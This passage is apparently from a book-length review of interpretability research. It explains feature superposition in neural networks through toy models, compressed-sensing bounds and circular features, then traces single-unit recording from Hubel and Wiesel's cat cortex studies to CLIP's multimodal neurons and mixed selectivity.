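*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that representing features as directions suits neural networks because most of what a network does is linear. A unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so it can pick out a feature in one step if the feature has a direction. A feature encoded nonlinearly would take extra layers to decode.

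That argument runs together two claims, which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate. Linear representation is the formula above. Linear accessibility means that for every feature there is also a probe vector $\mathbf b_i$ that recovers its strength, so that $\mathbf b_i\cdot h\approx z_i$. Multiplying out,

$$\mathbf b_i\cdot h=\sum_j z_j\,(\mathbf b_i\cdot\mathbf w_j),$$

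so the probe for "cat" has to be nearly perpendicular to the direction of "happy", but the directions of "cat" and "happy" need not be perpendicular to each other. Smolensky used the same trick when he read a role with a vector other than the role itself. It also means that the direction that best detects a feature and the direction that the network adds to represent it can be quite different.

### How many directions fit

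A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles. It has room for vastly more at nearly right angles. To see why, build vectors at random by setting each of the $m$ entries to $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$ with a coin toss. Each vector has length 1. The dot product of two of them is an average of $m$ coin tosses, so it is usually close to zero, and the chance that it exceeds $\varepsilon$ in either direction is at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. Among $N$ vectors there are fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so a set without a single bad pair must exist as long as

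$$N<e^{m\varepsilon^2/4}.$$

Suppose we accept overlaps up to 0.2, which keeps every pair of directions within about 12 degrees of a right angle. The formula then guarantees about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and, because doubling the dimensions squares the number, about 485 million in 2,000.

Interference from all the active features adds up, so small overlaps between pairs do not guarantee accurate readings. If $k$ features are active, each with strength at most 1, and no overlap exceeds $\mu$, a reading can be wrong by as much as $k\mu$. Keeping this error small requires shrinking the overlaps in proportion to $1/k$, which takes a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2\log n$. Garg and colleagues prove that any linear method that must work for every combination of $k$ features needs at least on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac nk$ dimensions, so no choice of directions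 and probes can do much better. A layer can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions, but only if few of them are active at once.

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that began growing rapidly in the mid-2000s, does better by using a nonlinear decoder. It studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements. This is impossible in general, since many lists yield the same measurements, but it becomes possible if nearly all the numbers are known to be zero. Among all the lists of feature strengths that would produce the observed activations, the standard decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions (random ones will do), it recovers every $k$-sparse list exactly from about $k\log(n/k)$ dimensions. For a million features with 20 active, $k\log(n/k)$ is about 216, compared with about 5,500 for $k^2\log n$, leaving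 out constant factors, which matter in practice.

The smaller number may not be enough for real networks, because one layer cannot run that search. Garg and colleagues show that giving each probe a bias and an activation function, which makes it an ordinary unit, does not lower the requirement by much. But their bound covers the worst combination of features, which may never occur in a given network. Vompa's *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) proves that about $k\log n$ dimensions are enough for a linear reading to succeed with high probability on any given input. Interference from different features partly cancels, as it does in Smolensky's bindings.

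Neuroscientists had already applied compressed sensing to the brain. In a 2012 review, Surya Ganguli and Haim Sompolinsky discussed the hypothesis that a brain area computes with sparse codes and compresses them to send them along a limited number of fibres. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this earlier work and say that feature superposition "isn't a novel idea". They found that the neuroscience they had read did not address how often features occur together, which determines whether sharing dimensions is worthwhile.

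### The toy model

The superposition hypothesis holds that networks store more features than they have dimensions. On this view, a small network approximately simulates a much larger one in which every feature has its own unit, but with some interference between features. To test whether ordinary training would find such a solution, Elhage and colleagues built the simplest network in which it could.

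The input is a list $x$ of $n$ made-up features. Each one is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ dimensions, $h=Wx$, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\mathsf T}Wx+b\right).$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Column $\mathbf w_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the same columns serve to read the features back. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance $I_i$,

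$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2 .$$

With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a version without the ReLU always stores the five most important features at right angles and ignores the rest. The version with the ReLU does the same when the features are dense, but stores more of them as they become sparser. The less important features share dimensions first, usually in pairs that point in opposite directions. At high sparsity, even the most important features share dimensions.

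The reason is visible in the loss when a single feature is active with value 1:

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert\mathbf w_i\rVert^2+b_i)\right)^2+\sum_{i\ne j}I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf w_j\cdot\mathbf w_i+b_j)^2 .$$

The first sum rewards the network for representing features. The second penalises interference, but only where $\mathbf w_j\cdot\mathbf w_i+b_j$ is positive, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Two features in opposite directions therefore incur no interference penalty as long as they are never active together. Without the ReLU, negative interference is penalised as much as positive, and storing an extra feature never lowers the loss.

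Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, in which a network has one dimension for two on/off features, each on with probability $p$. If the network stores one feature and always reports the other as off, its average squared error is $p$. If it stores them as $+1$ and $-1$, it makes an error only when both are on, because they cancel and it reports both as off. The squared error is then 2, and this happens with probability $p^2$, so the average is $2p^2$. Storing both features gives a lower average error whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p=0.1$, for example, the error is 0.02 instead of 0.1.

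With this code, a linear readout of the single number can explain at most half of the variance in either feature, however rare the features are, but a ReLU readout becomes nearly perfect as the features become rarer. A linear probe can therefore score badly on a feature that the next layer could easily use.

Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and relative importance of the two features and found a phase change. The best solution switches abruptly from ignoring the extra feature to sharing, at the point where the loss of one arrangement drops below that of the other. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly and found a solution they had missed, in which both features point the same way. It occurs when the features are dense and both important. OpenAI and Redwood Research independently replicated *Toy Models*, and Redwood's researchers noticed that the phase diagram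 looked quite different with other activation functions.

### A pentagon worked through

Five equally important, sparse features in a plane settle into a regular pentagon. Each direction is 72 degrees from its two neighbours and 144 degrees from the other two, so the overlaps are $\cos72^\circ=0.309$ and $\cos144^\circ=-0.809$. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses the same pentagon to show that a plain linear reading of a feature gives 1.31 instead of 1 when the feature and one neighbour are both active.

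If the directions have length 1, a bias of $-0.309$ on every feature is just enough to cancel the interference from one neighbour. When only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the five sums before the bias are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. Subtracting 0.309 and setting negative results to zero leaves 0.691 for feature 1 and zero for the others. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

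| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature active, the network identifies it correctly but understates its strength. A trained network compensates by lengthening the directions. At about 1.2 times the length, with the bias adjusted to match, a full-strength feature comes out as exactly 1, though weaker ones still come out too low. When two neighbouring features are active, each raises the other's output. But when features 1 and 3 are active, each pushes the other below the threshold, so both vanish, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, appears at 0.309. With all five active, the directions sum to zero, and no decoder could distinguish the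 result from an empty input.

How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each of the five features is independently active 5% of the time, about 10% of the inputs with any active features have two or more. If each is active half the time, that share is 84%, and the pentagon is close to useless.

### Polygons and polytopes

To see what happens with many features, Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

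$$D_i=\frac{\lVert\mathbf w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat{\mathbf w}_i\cdot\mathbf w_j)^2},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf w}_i$ is $\mathbf w_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all the others scores 1. One might expect the scores to fall smoothly as the features become sparser, but they clustered at a few fractions, each belonging to a geometric figure.

| Figure | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
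|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these figures are solutions to the Thomson problem of placing electrons on a sphere as far apart as possible. The large space divides into small perpendicular subspaces, each containing one figure, so a feature interferes with only the few others in its subspace.

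The regular figures depend on all the features being alike. When one of the five features in a pentagon became somewhat rarer than the rest, the pentagon became distorted, leaving less room for that feature. When it was about 2.5 times rarer, the figure collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network dropped the rare feature. Correlations also affect the arrangement. Features that tend to occur together end up at right angles if there is room, side by side if there isn't, and merged into a single direction if space is very limited. Features that never occur together end up opposite each other. In a model with two groups of ten correlated features and only ten dimensions, the features within each group were at right angles and overlapped only with features in the other group.

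If that last result held in large models, one could ignore superposition on a narrow range of inputs. Elhage and colleagues point out that this would not help anyone who wants guarantees about a model's behaviour on all inputs.

### Computing with shared neurons

Storing features is of little use unless the network can also compute with them. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 features, which could now be negative. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, since $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features unless features share neurons. When the features were dense, each neuron served a single feature. When they were sparser, a few neurons each served several unimportant features, and when they were sparser still, all the neurons were highly polysemantic.

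Part of the mechanism could be read from the weights. One neuron might receive feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight $-\tfrac12$, and feed their outputs with the reciprocal weights, $\tfrac12$ and 2. When B is −1, the neuron's activation is $\tfrac12$, which correctly adds 1 to B's output and adds only a quarter to A's. When A is 1, the activation is 2, which correctly adds 1 to A's output but wrongly adds 4 to B's. In that case, another neuron inhibits B's output strongly enough to make the total negative, and the final ReLU sets it to zero, so the interference does no harm.

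A network can store many more features than it can compute. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit (2024) about networks that must output chosen "A and B" combinations of their inputs. A layer of width $m$ can represent a number of such features exponential in $m$, but a network of that width and fixed depth can compute only about $m^2/\log m$ of them. The limit applies to a design that has to handle any selection of combinations, and a network built for one selection might need less width.

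It is less clear whether training finds such solutions. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons that apparently computed a ReLU for each of 100 features. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced its advantage to an extra linear term that the network's design had added to the task, and the advantage disappeared when they removed that term. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the task without the extra term. With squared error, the network computed the ReLU for half the features and ignored the rest. With higher powers of the error (from 2.5 to 8), which penalize large errors more heavily, its errors were spread almost evenly over all the features. They examined the solution for the fourth power and found a shared code, with five to seven neurons for each feature. A low loss alone was therefore poor evidence of computation in superposition,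 and whether the network learned a shared code depended on the power of the error used in training.

Reading a computed feature out of a layer proves even less about whether the model uses it. Hänni and colleagues (2024) showed that a linear map can read every pairwise "and" of the inputs from a suitable random, untrained layer. A probe for such a combination could therefore succeed on a model that never uses it.

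### When can one recover the features?

The experimenters know all the features and their directions in the toy model, but neither in a real network. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove several results about when one can recover the variables behind the data, which they call latents, from the representation that training produces.

In their setting, $n$ latents generate the input by an unknown invertible process, and a network learns to predict a label from the input. The label probabilities depend on weighted sums of the latents. Let $n'$ be the number of these sums that are independent, and $m$ the width of the network's representation.

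- If $m\ge n'$, every optimal network represents those sums linearly. It could have scrambled them in any number of nonlinear ways, but the best solution does not, apart from leftover dimensions that the output ignores.
- If $m<n'$, the optimal representation is generally nonlinear.
- If $m=n=n'$, activations can't be negative, and the network keeps its total activity low, then each neuron encodes exactly one latent. This needs further assumptions about how the labels generate the latents.
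- If $m\ge n'$, at most $k$ latents are active at a time, and the true sums never confuse two different $k$-sparse combinations, then a sparse decoder can recover all $n$ latents from the network's representation, even when $n$ is larger than $m$.

The last theorem is the one that matters for superposition, and it suggests why sparse autoencoders might work. In experiments, a sparse decoder given the directions recovered the latents almost perfectly, while ordinary linear regression explained only about $n'/n$ of their variance. Interpretability researchers must also find the directions. When Zhou and Klindt tried that, the recovered latents correlated with the true ones at about 0.86 if only one was active at a time, and the correlation fell markedly as more became active.

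The proof for networks that are too narrow assumes that the latents fill out a region of their space, which they cannot do if only a few can ever be active at once. The result therefore leaves the strictly sparse case open, although it seems to count against the linear representation hypothesis in the networks where one expects superposition. Zhou and Klindt also assume that training reaches the best possible solution, and they regard the assumption that a true set of sparse latents exists as the largest gap between their theory and real data. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) starts from a similar model, in which a layer is a well-behaved matrix times a short list of active features, but treats it as a falsifiable hypothesis about language models.

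### Features that need more than one direction

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found some features that do not fit along a line. In the small language model GPT-2, the representations of the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do those of the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century. The researchers also found circles for days and months in a larger model, Mistral 7B.

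Any group of directions spans a space of several dimensions, so they needed a test for when a feature is really multidimensional. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a location, for example, and dog breeds exclude one another. The position of a day on a circle splits in neither way. One can write it as

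$$\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi d}{7}\right)\mathbf u+\sin\left(\tfrac{2\pi d}{7}\right)\mathbf v,$$

where $d$ is the number of the day, but the two strengths are not independent, because their squares always add up to 1.

To find candidates, they grouped similar directions in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders and scored each group by how hard it was to split into simpler features. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They had already noticed these three by eye, so the ranking is mainly a check that the scores make sense.

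A model might have a circle in its activations without using it. To test this, Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the equivalent questions about months, they got 125 and 143 of 144 right. The researchers then moved the model's representation of the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. When they tried points across the plane, including ones that no day occupies, the answer depended on the point's angle. Mistral also placed "very early on Monday" towards Sunday. GPT-2 has the same circles but got 8 of 49 right on days and 10 of 144 on months, so a model can have the representation without being able to do the arithmetic.

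Do these circles refute the linear representation hypothesis? Engels and colleagues distinguish two claims within it: that each feature lies along a single line, and that a layer's activations are a sparse sum of features. The circles count against the first. They are compatible with the second, because each circle lies in a flat plane and adds to the rest of the activations like any other feature. After an earlier version of the paper set off a debate, its authors and several critics largely agreed on this. The revised hypothesis replaces each direction with a small set of directions,

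$$h(x)=\sum_i V_i\,\mathbf z_i(x),$$

where $\mathbf z_i$ is now a short vector and the columns of the matrix $V_i$ span the feature's own small space. Different features' spaces have to be nearly perpendicular, so the theory of superposition carries over.

The reply preserves the hypothesis but exposes a problem with the methods built on it. If a feature spans a plane, a tool that looks for single directions will return fragments of it, and someone reading the fragments one by one could miss the circle. It is also unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few others that they could interpret, and could not tell whether few exist, most have more than two dimensions, or their search was too weak.

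Elhage and colleagues give an example of a properly nonlinear code that packs two numbers $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1 into one. The code keeps the first decimal digit of $x$ and puts the digits of $y$ after it, so 0.37 and 0.52 become 0.352. No direction corresponds to either number. Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks use such codes widely, since a network would have to unpack them before computing anything, but this is only an intuition.

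### From toy models to large ones

The toy model shows beyond reasonable doubt that superposition can happen. Ordinary training on sparse features leads a simple network to represent more features than it has dimensions. Because the experimenters chose the features, there is no dispute about what the network represents.

Elhage and colleagues' evidence that large models also store more features than they have dimensions was mainly that these models resemble the toy model. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, the proportion of polysemantic neurons rises with depth. One would expect this if the abstract features of later layers are rarer and so share neurons more. The pattern suggests that the toy model applies, but researchers already knew about polysemantic neurons and designed the toy model to explain them. Polysemantic neurons can also have other causes. Lecomte and colleagues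 (2024) found that random starting weights can leave several features on one neuron even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test, using a version of the toy model that makes a numerical prediction. The squared overlap between random directions averages $1/m$, where $m$ is the layer's width, so under strong superposition the loss should fall in proportion to $1/m$. For a set of open language models, they estimated the exponent as 0.91 ± 0.04, fairly close to the predicted 1. However, they had to treat each token as one feature, and they examined only the final step that turns activations into predictions. The match therefore supports superposition at that step but is little evidence about the intermediate layers.

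The geometry is much less well supported. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it seemed "too elegant to be true" and probably depended partly on their particular model. Scherlis and colleagues (2022) replaced the ReLU with a quadratic function and found large blocks of overlapping features where the original model had small polytopes. Prieto and colleagues (2026) used correlated features and found clusters and rings. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a regime in which, even with equally important features, the network stores more features than it has dimensions but still sacrifices some. The features of a language model differ in importance and frequency and are correlated in many ways, and any one of these properties is enough to distort or destroy a regular shape such as a pentagon.

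Superposition may also depend on a network's design. Elhage and colleagues could remove it from their toy models by penalising activity in the hidden layer, though this raised the loss, and Barez and colleagues treat it as something that current architectures permit and others might prevent. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* endorses small solvable models as a source of intuition, but predicts that a good theory of realistic networks will fail in many small, handcrafted cases. If so, the toy model's polytopes could be exact and repeatable but occur only in small networks.

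## Recording single units: from the cat's visual cortex to neurons in image models

Toy models can suggest what to look for in a large network, but researchers still have to examine the network itself. The simplest method is to record from one unit, present many inputs and note which excite it. Neuroscientists relied on this method for decades because their electrodes could pick up only one cell, or a few neighbouring cells, at a time. Interpretability researchers can record every unit of a network at once, but much of their early work used the same method.

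### Slits of light

Hubel and Wiesel's *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959) describes recordings from 24 cats. The striate cortex is the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Hubel and Wiesel anaesthetised each cat and gave it a muscle relaxant to keep its eyes still. They then advanced a sharpened tungsten wire into the cortex until it picked up the electrical impulses of one cell, and shone patterns of light into the eyes. The rate at which a cell fires impulses corresponds to the activation of an artificial unit.

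Stephen Kuffler had already mapped cells in the cat's retina with small spots of light. A spot in the centre of such a cell's receptive field excites it and a spot in the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the reverse. When Hubel and Wiesel used the same spots while recording from the cortex, the cells did not respond. According to *The life of the cortical column*, they had been recording from one cell for hours in 1958 when they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the instrument and the cell "went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the faint, moving shadow of the slide's edge, not to the dot.

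Cortical receptive fields had excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side, often in long strips. One cell had a vertical excitatory strip with an inhibitory region on either side. A narrow vertical slit of light excited it strongly, but a horizontal slit had no effect. A small spot in the centre excited it weakly, and a large spot covering the whole field did nothing.

A single artificial unit can reproduce all four results. Give it nine inputs in a three-by-three grid, with these weights:

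$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&2&-1\\-1&2&-1\\-1&2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Light on the middle column gives a sum of 6, and light on the middle row gives 0, because excitation and inhibition cancel. The central square alone gives 2, and the whole grid gives 0. Hubel and Wiesel explained their cell the same way, by adding up the regions the light covered. Other cells had horizontal or oblique strips, so each responded best to light at the orientation of its strips.

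Hubel and Wiesel recorded several hundred cells but based their findings on 45, each of which they studied for two to nine hours. They warned that they might have missed many cells that were silent without a stimulus. For *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (1962), they recorded from forty cats and stimulated the retina continually while they searched for cells. That would reveal some silent cells, but only those that responded to the patterns they used.

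### Barlow's neuron doctrine

In 1972 the British neuroscientist Horace Barlow turned this approach into a theory of perception. Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* lists its five principles, which Barlow called "dogmas" and admitted were speculative. The first is that we can understand the nervous system well enough by describing what each cell does and how it influences and responds to other cells. The fourth is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as a word's meaning. The fifth is that faster firing means greater certainty that the cell's feature is present.

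David Marr, who developed computational theories of vision, objected that the first dogma leaves out what the system is computing. You could describe every cell correctly and still not know what problem the cells solve together.

Barlow's "small selection" of neurons is less extreme than a "grandmother cell", a single neuron for each familiar person or thing. *The Value of Failure in Science* traces that term to a joke Jerome Lettvin told in a 1969 MIT lecture. In the joke, a neurosurgeon removes the cells that encode a patient's mother and then moves on to grandmothers.

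### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, found cells surprisingly like those in Lettvin's joke. They recorded from eight patients with severe epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory.

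In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers later showed the patient three to eight different pictures of each subject that had excited at least one unit. Over 21 sessions they recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single cells and the rest were small groups of cells that the electrode could not separate. 132 units responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to varied pictures of the same subject. For a unit to count among the 51, its firing had to separate the pictures of that subject from all the others better than it separated any of 99 randomly chosen sets.

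The best-known cell was tested with 87 pictures. It fired for all seven that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and barely fired for most of the others. It did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. In another patient, a cell responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. These three have no visual features in common, so the cell must have been responding to something more abstract.

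Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that each cell represents a single person, partly because eight of the 51 units responded to two different subjects. The researchers also thought that if only one subject could excite a cell, they would have been unlikely to find a picture of it so quickly. If a patient knew 10,000 people, places and things, and each unit responded to just one, 94 pictures would excite about nine of the 993 units, but 132 responded. The comparison is rough, since many units were groups of cells and the researchers chose some pictures after interviewing the patient, but the gap is wide. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*.

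A small set of pictures can also cause researchers to miss selective units. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 of which also responded to the matching written name. Any unit that stayed silent might have been selective for a subject the researchers didn't show.

### The same experiment on an artificial network

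An experimenter can run a network on a million images and keep the ones that most excite a given unit. These are called dataset examples. Feature visualisation creates an image instead. It starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the unit's activation $a_u$, and changes all the pixels of the image $x$ slightly in the direction that raises it:

$$x \leftarrow x+\eta\,\nabla_x a_u(x),$$

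where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After many repetitions, the image may show a recognisable object or texture. Hubel and Wiesel had to guess which stimulus to try next and found the decisive one by accident, whereas the gradient $\nabla_x a_u$ gives the next image directly.

This procedure alone often produces images close to noise, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking pictures. The result then depends partly on those constraints. Hu and colleagues warn that such images can look compelling while having little to do with the model's computation. In 2024 Robert Geirhos and colleagues built networks whose visualisations showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks processed ordinary images.

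Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, used both methods on OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP. They found units that responded to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words. Team member Nick Cammarata noticed the connection with the human recordings, and the team framed the whole article around it. CLIP had no neuron specifically for Jennifer Aniston, but its *Friends* neuron responded to her.

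Donald Trump was the only person with a neuron in every CLIP model that Goh and colleagues examined. To study this neuron, they collected about 650 images that excited it to different degrees and labelled them by hand. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The neuron also responded to caricatures of him and to "Make America Great Again" hats.

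A network can recognise a concept even when researchers cannot find a neuron for it. OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*, reports that CLIP could often recognise photographs of San Francisco, but that the researchers could find neither a San Francisco neuron nor an obvious combination of neurons such as "California" and "city".

| Finding | Inputs | Evidence that the unit was selective |
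|---|---|---|
| Orientation-tuned cells, 1959 | Spots, slits and edges of light | A map of excitatory and inhibitory regions that explained the response to each pattern |
| Aniston neuron, 2005 | 87 pictures | Firing separated her pictures from the others better than it separated 99 random sets |
| Trump neuron, 2021 | About 650 labelled images | Over 90% of the images that excited it most strongly were related to Trump |

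To count as a contribution, each study had to show that a unit responded selectively to something interesting, but not that the rest of the brain or network used the response. Hubel and Wiesel came closest to explaining the response, because their maps related it to the position of the light. Quian Quiroga and colleagues linked their cells to memory and noted that people who have lost the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures normally, so the patient probably didn't need the Aniston cell to see Aniston in a picture.

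Goh and colleagues had some evidence that CLIP uses individual neurons when it classifies images. Its "finance" neuron responds to piggy banks and to the written string "$$$", and adding that string to a picture of a dog could make the model classify the dog as a piggy bank. We would expect this error if the model relied on the neuron, but the added text also changes the activity of many other units.

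### Units that respond to unrelated things

Looking for the best stimulus works well if each unit responds to one kind of thing. In 2016 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune pointed out that a single visualisation could miss part of what a unit detects, because a "grocery store" unit has to respond to rows of produce as well as to a shopfront. Both belong to one concept, but other units respond to things with no obvious connection. By 2018 interpretability researchers were stressing that these polysemantic neurons were a problem.

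One unit in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responds to cats' heads and to cars. Goh and colleagues concluded that it responds to either one, rather than to something they share, such as the slightly similar look of eyes and headlights. Feature visualisation had produced a complete cat's head, with whiskers, and also the chrome and corners of a car. The unit's activation is therefore ambiguous to anyone trying to work out what the next layer receives.

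Polysemantic neurons were common but not universal. In a random sample of 50 neurons from one layer of CLIP, Goh and colleagues classed 76% as interpretable and 18% as polysemantic with interpretable parts, and could not interpret the other 6%. Some polysemantic neurons responded to subjects that seemed related, such as one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. These neurons may have first responded to the shared spelling and later to the places and people.

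Polysemantic neurons were an anomaly in Kuhn's sense for researchers who expected each unit to represent one feature. Superposition became the leading explanation in interpretability. Neuroscientists already knew of cells with similarly confusing responses, but explained their usefulness differently.

### Mixed selectivity

Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing a memory task. A monkey saw two objects in sequence and had to remember both the objects and their order. In some blocks of trials it then had to recognise the sequence when it appeared again, and in others it had to recall it by choosing the objects in order. With four possible objects there are 12 sequences, so the two kinds of test gave 24 conditions.

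Many cells responded to combinations of objects and tests in ways that were hard to summarise. Rigotti and colleagues removed individual cells' selectivity for one aspect of the task, such as the kind of test, from the data, but could still decode that aspect from the population. For example, a cell might fire for a cup during recognition and for a ball during recall. It fires equally in both tests on average, so a researcher can't tell from this cell alone which test is under way. But if the researcher can tell from other cells which object the monkey saw, this cell's firing is enough to identify the test. Hu and colleagues cite the result as a warning that studying cells one by one can miss how a population organises information.

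Rigotti and colleagues also argued that mixing lets later neurons separate conditions in more ways. Suppose two variables, $a$ and $b$, can each be 0 or 1, and one cell represents each variable. The four conditions are then the corners of a square. A later neuron that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the two cells' activity divides the corners with a straight line. There are 16 ways to sort the four corners into two groups, and a line can produce 14 of them. The other two are "exclusive or", which could not be read out from the code with separate colour and shape units, and its opposite.

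Now add a cell that fires only when both variables are 1, so its activity is $ab$. The corner where both are 1 rises out of the plane of the other three, the four points span three dimensions, and all 16 divisions become possible. "Exclusive or", for example, is

$$a+b-2ab.$$

The mixing has to be nonlinear, because a cell with activity $a+b$ would have added nothing that the later neuron can't already compute. With more variables, cells that mix them in varied nonlinear ways can raise the number of dimensions much further, and a simple readout can then learn many more responses to the same situations.

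The dimensionality of the neural population's activity fell on trials in which the monkeys made a mistake. This links mixing to behaviour, although something else, such as a lapse of attention, could have caused both.

### Are they the same thing?

Zhou and Klindt treat "mixed selectivity" and "polysemanticity" as two names for one phenomenon. That seems right as a description of single-unit recordings, since in both cases a neuron responds to several variables and one label doesn't capture them. But the usual explanations of the two are nearly opposite. Superposition represents many features in too few dimensions, which causes interference between them, and it works only if few are active at once. In the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, the objects and the kind of test matter together on every trial, and nonlinear mixing spreads a few variables over more dimensions than they strictly need, which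 makes readout easier.

A recording from one polysemantic unit can't distinguish these explanations. Telling them apart requires knowing roughly how many variables the population represents, how that number compares with the dimensionality of its activity, and whether the variables normally occur together. Both explanations could also hold for the same network. Nonlinear mixing doesn't have to be learned for a purpose, as Hänni and colleagues showed with an untrained layer.

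A neuron's selectivity can also depend on whether its output can be negative. When Zhou and Klindt tested their theorems on synthetic data, individual neurons came to match individual variables only if the variables were sparse and non-negative and the neurons' outputs were also restricted to non-negative values. In the other networks, each neuron responded to a mix of variables, although a linear readout could recover the variables just as well.

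### Selectivity and importance

A clear response is interesting only if the unit matters to what the network does. Ari Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether selective units matter more than others. They adapted a measure of selectivity from neuroscience,

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is a unit's average activation for the class of image that excites it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the others. The measure is 0 for a unit that treats all classes alike and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. When they removed units from image classifiers, a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much accuracy the network lost. Units with confusing responses mattered about as much as the ones that were easy to interpret.

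This was awkward because researchers often presented their most selective units as their best findings. But overall accuracy can hide a unit's importance to a particular class. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, removing a unit that is essential to one class might lower accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. David Bau and colleagues (2020) instead looked for effects on particular outputs, and found interpretable units that mattered. In a network that generates pictures, for example, switching off units that responded to trees removed trees from the scenes.

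*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reported similar effects in Topo-Omni, a model in which units that respond to the same category lie close together. Suppressing the most face-selective 10% of units in its vision component changed how well the model categorised images, and driving selective regions biased the model towards the categories those regions respond to. These experiments changed large groups of units, so they are stronger evidence for the importance of selective populations than of any single unit.

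The findings are compatible. Morcos and colleagues showed that one can't infer a unit's importance from its selectivity, and Bau and colleagues showed that some selective units are important. An experimenter who finds a selective unit like the Trump neuron therefore has to test what it does.

### Larger networks

The value of studying single units also depends on how they change as networks grow. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. They looked for "Rosetta neurons", which have close counterparts in independently trained models. They ran two models on the same inputs and correlated the activity of every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. A pair counted only if each neuron was the other's best match.

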